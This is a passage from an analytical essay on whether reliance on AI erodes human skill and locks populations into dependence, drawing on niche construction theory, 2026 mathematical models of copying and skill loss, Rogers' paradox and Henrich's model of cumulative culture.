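Laland replies that niche construction, unlike climate, depends on the animals living in it, often over many generations, and pushes conditions in particular directions because animals act in particular ways. He also thinks the theory has led people to ask better questions. Biologists long believed that the ability to digest milk had spread before dairying, and he credits researchers sympathetic to niche construction with showing that dairying came first. The sceptics answer that one mistaken hypothesis doesn't discredit the framework biologists were using.

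In *Niche Markets*, a review of the book by Odling-Smee and colleagues, Manning and Godfray (2004) admired how the book connected distant parts of ecology but found few general conclusions in its models. They also noted that ecologists had known for nearly a century that pioneer plants alter the ground in ways that let other species replace them. They argued that proving niche construction is everywhere does not guarantee that it will teach anyone anything new. Experiments since then have produced clearer cases of the feedback, including some in microbes, but have not settled the argument over what to call it.

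The sceptics seem to be right that the theory is mostly a way of organising known feedbacks, though a useful one. The label hardly matters for premise 2, because both sides accept that organisms can change the selection acting on their descendants. But the sceptics' complaint that the theory is too broad does matter. If any change to an office counts as niche construction, premise 2 is true of every tool ever made and has no bearing on disempowerment.

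The two sides also disagree about whether niche construction tends to help the organisms that do it. The sceptics see no reason why it should. Laland thinks it usually does in the short term, but accepts that an activity that helps now may do harm over many generations. Neither position guarantees that people who rearrange their work around AI will leave their successors better off, or gives any reason to think they will leave them worse off.

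### Selection among habits

Genes change too slowly to matter for AI, but people can respond to an altered environment without genetic change. Dairying has long been widespread on the Mongolian steppe, although lactase persistence has never been common there (Callaway, 2022, *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*). Fermentation helps people in this position because yoghurt and cheese contain less lactose than milk, and *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* describes both as ways for adults without lactase to consume more milk. A supply of milk can therefore favour the practice of fermentation as well as genes for lactase persistence.

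In twentieth-century Britain, several species of bird learned to peck through the foil caps of milk bottles on doorsteps and drink the cream. The habit spread partly because birds noticed others at a bottle, but each opened bottle also made the habit easier for the next bird to learn. Later experiments, which Odling-Smee and colleagues describe, showed that a bird could pick it up after finding a bottle that was already open, with no other bird in sight.

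In the kind of cultural niche construction that matters for AI, inherited conditions favour some learned traits over others. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman also use the phrase for culture that alters selection on genes. The equation for R still works if we replace the two gene variants with two ways of drafting a decision, and a generation with a year or a cohort of trainees. None of the numbers carry over, nor does the rule that selection reverses at exactly 0.5.

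### What an AI-dependent workplace would pass on

Developers usually train an AI system as if the world will stay the same once people start using it. In the standard mathematics, the rules for what happens next do not depend on how the system behaves. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do, because people, institutions and other AI systems all adapt to the system. This is much the same correction that Lewontin made to evolutionary theory, with the AI system in place of the organism.

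Trivedi and colleagues give radiology as one example. Junior radiologists learn to read scans with AI annotations already on them, while seniors get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. The AI then learns from doctors who have mostly confirmed its suggestions. In hiring, another of their examples, candidates rewrite their CVs and recruiters change what they look for once employers screen applications by algorithm. They add that a company can update an AI system in days, while laws, routines and skills take months or years to catch up. These scenarios are plausible, but the paper offers no data on whether training or staffing has changed in this way.

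Five features of a workplace seem especially likely to outlast the people who brought them about.

| What newcomers inherit | How it could favour reliance | What would show a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Curricula | Courses stop teaching the unaided skill | In the same job, graduates of the new course rely on AI more than graduates of the old one, and the old course stays closed even where AI use falls |
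| Staffing levels | Budgets assume that AI does much of the work | Offices that lose access to AI cannot clear an ordinary workload and do not get the posts back |
| Expected speed | Rules and customers demand a pace that unaided workers cannot match | With the same software, unaided workers get fewer promotions or leave sooner where deadlines are shorter |
| File formats | Documents become too long or too technical to handle without AI | Unaided work takes longer on new files than on old ones of similar difficulty |
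| Supply of teachers | Few people can still teach the unaided skill | Teaching posts stay empty even after pay rises |

Counting AI users would reveal little about any of these. Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman make a similar point about yam farmers in West Africa. The farmers cut clearings in the forest, rainwater collected there, mosquitoes bred in it, and the resulting malaria favoured the sickle-cell gene, which protects people who have one copy. The amount of yam farming would not correlate clearly with the frequency of the gene, because the gene's spread depends on standing water, which depends on rainfall as well as farming. In an office, the equivalent of standing water is the deadline or the number of trainee posts. Those can also change for reasons other than AI, since a council might cut trainees to save money or shorten its deadline because voters want more houses. So a study would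 need to compare councils that adopted AI at different times, and check whether the changes followed adoption or were happening everywhere.

A fall in average skill would not be enough evidence of selection either. Levins and Lewontin distinguish a population that changes because each member changes in the same way, as stars do when they age, from one that changes because some types become more common than others. Only the second involves selection. If all twelve planners lose skill from lack of practice, the average falls, but a new planner could still arrive with the skill and do well. If planners who draft by hand keep missing the deadline and leaving, the office is selecting against them and will keep doing so with each new group.

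The five features would also fade at very different speeds, which k₁ measures in the model. A software subscription is like the spider's web, because it disappears as soon as people stop renewing it. A council could repeal its deadline in an evening, though applicants might keep expecting an answer in two weeks. Teachers are closer to the earthworms' soil, because anyone replacing them has to learn the skill, practise it for years and then find pupils. Nobody has estimated k₁ for any of the five features, and the case for premise 2 depends heavily on whether k₁ is high for the ones that matter most.

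People can also create conditions that favour unaided skill. If planners had to pass a licensing exam without AI, courses would have to teach drafting, and examiners would have to be able to mark it. New planners would inherit the exam requirement just as they inherit the deadline.

The clearest test would be an interruption unrelated to the users' skill, such as the bankruptcy of an AI supplier. If offices that lost access returned to their old output within a few months, with the same budgets and about as many applications, they could not have inherited much that mattered. If they were still struggling three years later, premise 2 would be much better supported.

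## How copying successful AI users can erode skill

Premises 1 and 3 describe a loop in which people copy successful AI users, lose skill, and then have less reason to go back to working without AI. Several research groups modeled this loop mathematically in 2026. Their models can't establish that it is happening anywhere, but they give the conditions for it, which are stricter than the planning office story suggests.

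### Payoffs, copying and skill

Frigerio and colleagues, whose thresholds for switching to AI and back appeared earlier, imagine a large population doing one kind of task. Each person works either unaided or with AI. Unaided work pays

b_h × s

where s is the person's own skill, which runs from a floor η up to 1, and b_h is the value of unaided work by someone fully skilled. AI-assisted work pays

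b_a − c × x

where b_a is its value when hardly anyone else uses AI, x is the share of people who use it, and c is the strength of crowding. Crowding matters where people pay for originality. It would be strong for advertising slogans and close to zero for planning decisions, since an applicant does not mind if her refusal reads like everyone else's. The second formula leaves out skill, so an expert and a beginner earn the same once both use AI.

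Each person occasionally compares their payoff with that of someone picked at random. If the two work in different ways, the first copies the second with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much higher the second person's payoff is and β is how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At β = 0.5, a value Frigerio and colleagues use in simulations, a person copies someone with an equal payoff 50% of the time and someone whose payoff is 0.4 higher 55% of the time. Differences in payoff therefore shift a population only over many comparisons. A few people also switch at random.

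Copying an expert's way of working does not give a worker the expert's skill. After years of using AI, a worker might give it up to imitate a well-paid expert who works without it, and find that she now earns very little.

Skill changes at a rate of

ε(1 − s) while working unaided, and ε(η − s) while using AI

so it climbs towards 1 with practice and sinks towards the floor without it. The constant ε sets the speed. Frigerio and colleagues cite work implying that unpractised cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months. With a half-life of two months and a floor of zero, an expert who stops practising has half her skill after two months and a quarter after four.

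For the population as a whole, these rules give two equations, one for average skill and one for adoption:

ds/dt = ε[1 − (1 − η)x − s]

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[b_a − cx − b_h s] + m(1 − 2x)

In the second equation, the square bracket is the pay advantage of using AI, x(1 − x) reflects how often users and non-users meet, and m is the rate of random switching. This simple version assumes that every unaided worker has the population's average skill.

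If adoption stays at x for long enough, average skill settles at 1 − (1 − η)x. Putting that into the pay advantage gives

b_a − b_h + Γx, with Γ = b_h(1 − η) − c

As adoption goes from nobody to everybody, skill loss lowers the payoff from working unaided by b_h(1 − η), and crowding lowers the payoff from working with AI by c. Premise 3 holds in this model when Γ is positive, because each new user then makes AI relatively more attractive to the rest. Without random switching, the population has two stable states if b_a lies between b_hη + c and b_h. With random switching, it can have two stable states only if Γ is greater than 8m, and then only for some values of b_a. When Γ is negative, crowding has a larger effect than skill loss, and for a range of b_a the population settles at a mixture of the two ways of working.

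### A worked example

Suppose a fully skilled person earns 1 unaided (b_h = 1), skill can fall to zero (η = 0), crowding is 0.25, the benefit of AI is 0.6 and nobody switches at random. Then Γ is 0.75. Once skills have adjusted, pay looks like this:

| Share using AI | Average skill | Unaided work pays | AI-assisted work pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
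| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 53% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The tipping point is (1 − 0.6)/0.75, or 53% adoption. Below it, unaided workers earn more, and people copy them until nobody uses AI. Above it, people copy AI users until everyone uses AI. Each person then earns 0.35, compared with 1 in a fully skilled population. No one gains right away by giving up AI, because someone with no skill earns nothing unaided.

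For the population to return, AI-assisted work at full adoption has to pay less than nothing, so the benefit of AI must fall below 0.25. In the other direction, a population of experts takes up AI only when its benefit exceeds 1. (A little random switching narrows this range to the thresholds of 0.325 and 0.925 given earlier.)

Premise 1 is false at the top of the table, where experts earn 1 and AI users earn 0.6. AI would not spread by copying there, so something else has to push adoption past 53%, perhaps an employer's order, a free trial, or a group of newcomers who never learned the skill. Even a sudden jump in adoption might not be enough. If 80% of a fully skilled population took up AI overnight, they would earn 0.4 the next day while the unaided workers still earned 1. People would start returning to unaided work, and the outcome would depend on whether they did so before their skills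 faded.

AI use spreads without a push if its benefit is slightly above 1. At 1.1, the first user earns more than the experts around her, and copying eventually brings in everyone. Crowding cuts their earnings to 0.85, leaving them all worse off than before. If using AI left skill intact, adoption would stop at 40%, where people would earn 1 with or without it. Universal adoption here is the model's clearest case of sensible individual choices making everybody poorer, but with these numbers this loss occurs only in the narrow range where the benefit of AI is between 1 and 1.25.

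### When skill belongs to individuals

Treating everyone as average exaggerates how stuck the population is. Suppose one person gives up AI in the population where everybody earns 0.35. She earns nothing on the first day, but her skill passes 0.35 after about 0.6 of a half-life, or five to six weeks if the half-life is two months. From then on she earns more than anyone else, and people who notice can copy her.

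Frigerio and colleagues allow for this in a fuller version that follows each person's skill separately. The result depends on a ratio, ρ, which is the speed at which skill changes divided by the speed at which people switch ways of working. If ρ is small, people switch back and forth so often that everyone's skill stays near the average. If it is large, people stick with one way of working long enough to become experts or lose most of their skill. The average gap in skill between unaided workers and AI users settles at (1 − η)ρ/(1 + ρ), and Γ becomes

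b_h(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c

A larger ρ therefore weakens the feedback, because the people still working unaided are mostly those who kept their skill, and they keep earning well while the average falls. With ρ at about 1 and a little random switching, the threshold for return is about 0.79 and the threshold for adoption is about 0.96. This gap is much smaller than the one between 0.325 and 0.925, and it closes completely once ρ reaches about 2.8.

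In the worked example, where the benefit of AI is 0.6, raising ρ to 1 removes the lock-in because two stable states now exist only if the benefit is between 0.75 and 1. By the same formula, lock-in at a benefit of 0.6 requires ρ to be below about 0.54. If skill has a half-life of two months, lock-in therefore requires a person's choice today to become a poor guide to her later choices within about seven weeks. That may be true of someone who decides job by job whether to open a chatbot, but not of an office that signs a three-year contract, although the contract itself would keep the office using AI.

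But the persistence that weakens lock-in also splits the population by skill. Frigerio and colleagues compare populations in which about 40% of people use AI and average skill is about 0.6. When ρ is 0.03, nearly everyone's skill is close to that average, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. When ρ is 3, the standard deviation is about 0.42, because many people are near full skill and many others have almost none. These populations would look alike in a survey that reported only AI use and average skill.

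If everyone's skill fades, nobody is left who can check the AI system's work. When only some people lose their skill, the remaining experts can still check it, but everyone else is protected only if those experts answer to them, as a cardiologist answers to a patient with a pacemaker.

### Why more varied AI output can deepen lock-in

Crowding slows adoption, and Frigerio and colleagues calculate its strength from how much outputs overlap. They sort outputs into categories, assume that human work covers all of them evenly, and measure how much more concentrated AI-assisted work is. If a story can have one of four plots, this measure is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, when AI always produces the same plot, and zero when AI-written stories cover all four equally. Crowding equals this measure multiplied by the penalty for resembling a competitor.

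Making AI output more varied therefore reduces the crowding that discourages AI use. In the paper's calculation with ρ at 1, cutting the concentration of AI output from 0.125 to 0.05 lowers the threshold for return from 0.79 to 0.65. The threshold for adoption barely moves, from 0.96 to 0.95, because crowding has little effect when few people use AI. With more varied output, a population that had switched to AI would keep using it through a much larger fall in AI's benefit.

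The same change makes people better off in the simple worked example. If crowding falls from 0.25 to 0.10, full adoption gives a payoff of 0.50 instead of 0.35, but the tipping point drops from 53% to 44%, and the benefit of AI has to fall below 0.10 before anyone goes back to working without it. A developer could therefore make AI-assisted work more varied and, in doing so, make dependence on AI harder to reverse. This is a poor argument for keeping AI output uniform, because the calculation holds everything else fixed and variety has value of its own, including for the knowledge that people share.

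Where a population ends up also depends on how crowding grows as more people use AI. The discussion so far has assumed that each new user reduces the value of AI-assisted work by the same amount. If crowding is slight at first and then grows steeply, a population can tip from no AI use to partial use. In one of the paper's examples, which leaves out random switching, adoption that passes 18% rises to 82% and settles there. If crowding rises steeply at first and then levels off, a population can stay at about 10% adoption and tip into full use only if something pushes it past 78%. Frigerio and colleagues note that one estimate from data found crowding that levels off in this way. A population that seems stable at partial AI use could therefore still tip into full use.

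### Relearning decides whether people can return

Lambiotte independently developed a similar model and published it in November 2026, a month after Frigerio and colleagues published theirs. It describes more precisely the person who gives up AI while everyone around her uses it, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout. At first the model leaves out crowding and random switching, and a fully skilled person again earns 1.

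A holdout starts with almost no skill and improves for as long as she works without AI. Whenever she compares herself with a colleague, she might go back to AI, and she is more likely to do so the less she earns. Anyone who copies her also starts with almost no skill. Unaided work therefore spreads only if each holdout converts more than one AI user, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time she holds out, exceeds the pay from AI-assisted work. If pay has only a weak influence on copying, the threshold is ρ/(1 + ρ).

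With the model's standard settings, a population returns to unaided work if the payoff from AI is below 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold to 0.49. The speed at which skill erodes doesn't affect the threshold, because a population that uses AI for long enough loses all its skill anyway. Lambiotte's simulations, which placed 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, gave a similar threshold. The holdouts' chance of winning over the population disappeared at a payoff between 0.30 and 0.34, whether skill eroded slowly or four times as fast.

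Faster skill erosion instead lowers the level of AI adoption at which a population tips into dependence. When AI's payoff is 0.6, this tipping point is 71% adoption if skill erodes at half the standard speed, 59% at the standard speed and 48% at double the standard speed. These figures assume, as in the worked example, that skills have had time to adjust.

Two remedies therefore have different effects. Software that makes users do some of the thinking slows erosion, so a population can use more AI before it tips, but it doesn't change the threshold for return. Training for people who want to work unaided raises that threshold. The planning office needs this training but will struggle to provide it, because everyone who could teach it has retired. The model keeps the speed of relearning constant, but if premise 2 is right and the supply of teachers shrinks, relearning will slow down just when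 people need it, and the threshold for return will fall.

Crowding of c raises the threshold for return by exactly c. In the worked example, with crowding of 0.25 and Lambiotte's standard speeds, the threshold is 0.25 + 0.32 = 0.57. The benefit of AI is 0.6, so the population would remain locked in by a narrow margin. The margin looked much wider in the simple version, where everybody had average skill, because the benefit had to fall to 0.25 for return to occur.

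### Who holds the skill

Two populations with the same AI use and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. For example, two populations might each have 1,000 people, of whom 700 use AI and 300 work unaided. In each, 600 people are experts, the other 400 have no skill, and using AI has a payoff of 0.6. In the first population, all 300 unaided workers and 300 of the AI users are experts. In the second, only 120 of the unaided workers and 480 of the AI users are. According to the dividing line that Lambiotte found in simulations, the first population returns to unaided work, while everyone in the second ends up using AI.

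In these simulations, skill held by an unaided worker influenced the outcome about three times as much as the same skill held by an AI user, because people copy the success they can see. An unaided expert earns a payoff of 1, and colleagues notice. An expert who uses AI earns the same as any other AI user, so her skill gives colleagues no reason to copy her, and it fades while she uses AI. Her skill helps only if she returns to unaided work before it is gone.

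Average skill was still a fair predictor. For populations that started with 70% adoption, it predicted 86% of outcomes correctly, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common outcome. A calculation that tracked each group's average skill and the spread of skill among unaided workers got 97% right. In a real profession, it is therefore worth separately measuring the skill of people who still work without AI, because a profession whose best members have all moved to AI could look healthy on average and be close to a tipping point.

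### A few months of low prices

Lambiotte also simulated a temporary improvement in what AI offers, such as a period of low prices. The benefit of AI started at 0.6, a level at which most people worked unaided, then rose to 1.2 for a while before returning to 0.6. In these simulations, people chose at random at 2% of their decision points, which kept a few AI users around for others to copy.

The outcome depended almost entirely on how long the price cut lasted. When it lasted 15 units of time, none of 20 simulated populations stayed with AI. At 16 units, 30% did, and at 17 or more, all of them did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the threshold is roughly four months. The populations that stayed with AI were still mostly using it when the simulation stopped 400 units later, or more than seven years at that weekly rate.

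The time needed, or critical length, fell from 37 units to 11 as Lambiotte made erosion sixteen times faster. It is longer when fewer choices are random, because AI then has a smaller group of users to spread from. With random choices at 0.5% of decision points, it was about 24 units.

Adoption also lags behind changes in the benefit of AI. When the benefit rose from 0.1 to 1.2 over the equivalent of about two years, adoption did not reach half the population until the benefit was 1.11. With unlimited time to adjust, the population would have switched at about 0.82. Low adoption while AI is improving rapidly is therefore weak evidence that adoption will stay low.

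The four months depend on the weekly decisions, a benefit that doubles overnight and people who never think ahead, so the figure is not a forecast.

### Models without copying

People in these two models never ask what AI will do to their skill, so it is natural to suppose that foresight would save them. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, find that it may not. In their model, a manager who fully understands skill loss decides what share, u, of a worker's task to hand to AI. The worker produces

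(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where S is her skill, α is help that does not depend on her skill, β is help that grows with it, and γ reflects the fact that the easiest tasks go to AI first. Her skill drifts towards a level that is lower the more the manager hands over.

With the values that Caosun and Aral use to illustrate the case β = 1, and with α set to 1, the manager's best choice is to hand over 12.5% of the work to AI. Output first jumps from 1 to about 1.11. Skill then sinks to 0.875, and output settles at about 0.98, lower than before AI arrived. The manager still prefers this because the gains come earlier than the losses. With the other values unchanged, the same thing happens for any α between 0.75 and 1.25. Above that range, AI also improves output in the long run, as long as the manager doesn't hand over the whole task.

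This choice could be a reasonable trade-off for a worker who makes it about her own career. Caosun and Aral use the word "trap" only for cases where the worker ends up worse off than if nobody had adopted AI. This can happen when her manager cares less about the future than she does, or when her skill would have helped her get another job. They also find that when AI's help depends little on skill, experienced workers can reach their full potential while beginners lose all their skill. Copying can therefore lead to skill loss and a divided workforce, but both can also happen without it.

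Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach similar results with a model in which people choose how hard to work and effort builds skill. Better AI raises output at any given skill level, but it also leads people to try less, so over time there are fewer skilled people and total output can fall. Average output can also drop when AI sometimes fails. If the AI becomes more capable when it works but no more reliable, people may cut their effort so much that they produce less on average. In the long run, people can also split into skilled and unskilled groups if some are better than others at judging what AI produces.

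Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) leave out choice in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. They model reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge, each of which helps the other, and let AI strengthen or weaken these links. When they changed one link at a time, strengthening any of them raised both reasoning and knowledge, and weakening any of them lowered both. Combinations of changes can remove the stable state or make the two rise and fall in cycles. Because the modeller decides whether AI strengthens or weakens each link, the model cannot predict whether AI will make people more or less able. The other models assume a loss from the start, but if AI use built skill, the loop in premise 3 would run the other way.

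### Models with a point of no return

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) treats AI use as a contagion, with people moving between not using AI, using it and depending on it persistently. Like the copying models, this contagion model produces tipping points and lock-in. David Krakauer found a similar loop in a model of one person and a tool, so tipping points do not depend on one particular rule for how people influence each other.

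Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make the most alarming prediction. Their equation for skill, H, is

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of work that people delegate, and α and β are the speeds of learning and forgetting. Delegation rises when AI is more capable than people, and social pressure adds to it. The important difference is the factor (H + 0.01), which makes learning depend on existing skill. Someone who has lost everything relearns about 25 times more slowly than someone who has kept half. In the models of Frigerio and Lambiotte, by contrast, people with the least skill improve fastest once they start practising.

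In Park and colleagues' simulations, average skill stays above 0.80 as long as AI's capability is below 0.80 of an expert's. Skill falls to 0.59 when AI's capability reaches 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to less than 0.05 at 0.95. It recovers so slowly from its lowest levels that they call the loss nearly irreversible. They propose regular interruptions and compulsory practice as remedies. Periodic AI failures made skill 2.7 times as high in the simulations, although unreliable AI can reduce output in Aouad and colleagues' model.

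This is also the only one of these models fitted to data on whole societies. Park and colleagues used 102 data points from the international PISA mathematics tests in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation, and it beats the alternatives they tried on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But they used internet access as a stand-in for delegation, so the fit contains almost no information about generative AI, and many other things affected schools in those years. The fit also tests only the equation for skill. They took internet access from records instead of calculating it with the equation for delegation, so the fit doesn't test the feedback that produces the collapse.

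Their other evidence is weaker still. For each of four fields, including aviation and colonoscopy, they chose a speed of forgetting that reproduced a single observed decline. They acknowledge that fitting one data point leaves no data to test the model. Their comparison of benchmark scores shows that GPT-4 had already passed the threshold of 0.85 in March 2023, so researchers should be able to look for the collapse in occupations that adopted AI early.

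### Assumptions behind the lock-in

Both copying models assume that the payoff from AI-assisted work doesn't depend on the user's skill. Lambiotte relaxed this assumption by adding a term that rewards skilled AI users. The range of benefits over which the model has two stable states shrank from 0.24 to 0.14 when each unit of skill added 0.2 to the AI-assisted payoff, and to 0.05 when it added 0.4. Lock-in weakens because AI-assisted work now gets worse as skill fades, and so gains less of an advantage over unaided work. Jobs differ in how much skill improves AI-assisted work. Caosun and Aral suggest that a senior partner gets little more than a first-year associate from AI that fills in a standard report, whereas a veteran consultant gets much more than a novice from AI when working out a client's strategy. Routine planning decisions seem closer to filling in a standard report.

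Both copying models also assume that anyone can meet and copy anyone else. But planners mostly see other planners, often in the same office. A group of unaided workers who saw mainly each other might keep working without AI even after the rest of the population had adopted it, and an office full of AI users might never see the unaided worker who would have changed their minds. A single tipping point for a whole economy, such as 53%, is therefore unlikely to mean much even if the mechanism is real.

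Apart from the attempt by Park and colleagues, nobody has calibrated these models on long-term data for a population. That would take repeated records of who uses AI, how long they keep using it and how well they work without it. Frigerio and colleagues suggest a partial test that needs less data. Their model implies that, in a population that has reached a steady state, there is a fixed relation between the spread of unaided skill, the share of AI users, and the skill gap between users and non-users. A single survey measuring both AI use and unaided skill could check this relation.

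The exact copying rule matters less. When Lambiotte had people in the model copy only those who earned more than they did, the range with two stable states narrowed only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20.

The models also hold the quality of AI fixed unless the modeller changes it. In the worked example, people end up poorer only if AI-assisted work at full adoption pays less than an expert earned before. If the benefit of AI rises above 1.25, everyone adopts it, loses their skill and earns more than before. The lock-in Frigerio and Lambiotte describe is therefore mainly a danger while AI is worse than a skilled person or only slightly better. Beyond that, losing the skill no longer leaves people with lower pay. In both copying models, planners earn nothing extra for being able to tell when a draft is wrong, so they never keep a skill in order to check the AI system or to be able to refuse it.

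## Learning from AI that learned from people

The skill models treat the quality of AI as given, but AI systems learn much of what they know from people's writing. If planners asked an AI system about local flooding instead of visiting sites, the system would have no new reports to learn from, and its answers would go out of date as the river moved. This raises the question of what happens to a society's shared knowledge when people learn from AI systems trained on human writing.

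### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, the anthropologist Rogers (1988) studied a simpler version of this problem by imagining an animal, the snerdwump, whose environment keeps changing. A snerdwump can put effort into working out for itself which behaviour suits the environment, or it can copy a random member of the previous generation without effort.

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1, finding it costs 0.3, and the environment has a 5% chance of changing each generation. Outdated behaviour is worth nothing on average. Finding out therefore always pays 0.7. Copying pays

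(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

where p is the share of the population that copies and u is the chance of a change.

| Share who copy | Copying pays | Finding out pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The first copiers do well because nearly everyone they could copy has recently checked the environment. As copying spreads, more of them copy other copiers, and the behaviour they pick up is based on older information. Copying stops spreading when about 88% of the population copies, because it then does no better than checking the environment directly. The average payoff at that point is 0.70, the same as before anyone copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox. The average payoff would be highest, at about 0.81, if around 60% copied, but anyone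 still checking for herself could then do better by switching to copying.

Rogers argued that if human culture does make people better off, some feature missing from his model must be responsible.

### Adding an AI system

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a simulation of 1,000 people. The right behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. Someone who tries to find it alone succeeds 66% of the time, or about 63% after a small penalty. People with the right behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving each step, compared with 85% for everyone else. When everyone tries to find the right behaviour alone, the population's understanding (the share of people who have it) settles at about 0.58.

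The AI system learns from everyone at once, so after each step its chance of being right becomes the population's average. Anyone can ask it without a penalty. Understanding still settled at about 0.58, even when Collins and colleagues made the AI system relatively more attractive by increasing the penalty for learning from other people or making that learning less reliable.

They then tried several remedies. Blocking the AI system whenever people would do better on their own greatly reduced reliance but did not change the long-run result. Updating the system more often helped only up to a point, which came later in a fast-changing world. Understanding rose when people checked the AI system's answer and worked the problem out themselves if it was wrong. If the AI system is right 60% of the time and a person working alone is right 63% of the time, this approach succeeds about 85% of the time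 (1 − 0.40 × 0.37). It helped less when the world changed very quickly.

That 85% assumes that people notice every wrong answer, which the planners in the invented office can no longer do.

Steering people towards a better source may also help. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report that software can resolve a variant of the paradox by narrowing down which ways of learning are worth trying. In a separate experiment, real users chose badly among several assistants when left to themselves.

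Collins and colleagues also simulated a loss of skill. Each time someone learned from the AI system, their chance of finding things out alone fell by a tenth, so seven uses cut it by more than half. With this loss, understanding settled below the level that checking had achieved without it. But when people could also learn from other people, even though this took more effort, they gradually moved away from the AI system and understanding stayed high. This requires other people who still know the answer, and in the planning office those people have retired.

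### Someone has to keep finding out

In these simulations, the AI system learns directly from what people do. A real language model learns from text, some of which other AI systems wrote. Le (2026) models this case in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*. In the model, people who find something out write down the truth, people who ask the AI system write down what it told them, and both kinds of text are used to train the next system.

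The AI system's accuracy settles at 1 − c, where c is the cost of finding out, or 70% with the numbers from the snerdwump example. If it were more accurate, more people would ask it and fewer would find things out themselves, so its successor would be less accurate. A better design doesn't raise this accuracy. About 12% of people have to keep finding things out, or 31% if AI systems write 60% of the training text directly.

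The paradox is weaker when the cost of finding out varies from person to person. Le also considers costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, with AI systems writing 30% of the text. The AI system is then right 81% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.84 instead of 0.70. The gains go to the people with the highest costs.

Everyone benefits when answers are easy to check. If checking an answer takes 0.05 off a learner's payoff and finding it out for oneself takes off 0.3, the average payoff still rises to 0.93. Checking stops helping once it takes off 0.21 or more.

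Loss of skill would make these problems worse, and could damage the AI system as well as its users. Le holds the cost of finding things out fixed, but it would presumably rise as people got out of practice. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the same formulas would put the AI system's accuracy at 50%, with only about 5% of people still finding things out.

Whether people check AI output may also depend on what they see others do. In simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), people checked less when they saw others use AI without checking, until the whole population relied on it too much. Making checks visible reversed this.

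### How skills build up over generations

In Rogers' model, behaviour is either right or wrong. Many skills instead improve gradually as each generation builds on what the last one could do, a process called cumulative culture. This process can also reverse, with skills declining from one generation to the next.

Aboriginal people reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when they could still walk there from mainland Australia. Rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

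Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that isolation could have caused such losses by leaving people with fewer others to learn from. In his model, each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical learner falls short by α, and β measures how widely the results vary. The average change in skill per generation is

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from the luckiest or most inventive learners. The gain grows with N because the best of a thousand attempts is usually better than the best of a hundred.

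For a difficult skill with α = 7 and β = 1, a population of 1,000 gains 0.48 per generation, but a population of 100 loses 1.82. For an easier skill with α = 3, even the population of 100 gains 2.18. This fits the Tasmanian record, in which some stone tools improved slightly while bone tools vanished.

The evidence is disputed. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and most Australian archaeologists take this to mean that people stopped fishing. One critic has argued that the bones came from the guts of seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear after the fish bones disappear, and that his argument doesn't depend on Tasmanians having given up fishing. He also accepts that they may never have had some of the missing tools. A 2018 study by Aoki reported no correlation between population size and the number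 of tools among recent hunter-gatherers. The model shows how a shrinking pool of learners could destroy a skill, but evidence from one island is not enough to establish that this usually happens.

### AI and the range of attempts

If AI made everyone's attempts more alike, a society could lose variation even if its population stayed the same size. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to Henrich's model. It compares supporting use ("AI Complement") with replacing use ("AI Substitute"). For example, a supporting user asks for suggestions and writes an essay herself, while a replacing user has the AI system write it.

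They assume that both kinds of use reduce copying errors and also narrow the range of results, and that replacing use does more of both. In their main comparison, supporting use cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, while replacing use cuts each by half. For 1,000 people with α = 1 and β = 0.5, Henrich's formulas give these results, measured against the skill of the person everyone copies:

| How everyone learns | Average learner | Best learner |
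|---|---|---|
| Without AI | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| Supporting use | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| Replacing use | −0.36 | +1.37 |

People who use AI as a replacement get closest to the expert on average, so anyone comparing colleagues has reason to copy them. But the next generation learns from the best person in this one, and when people use AI this way, that person improves on the old expert by only half as much.

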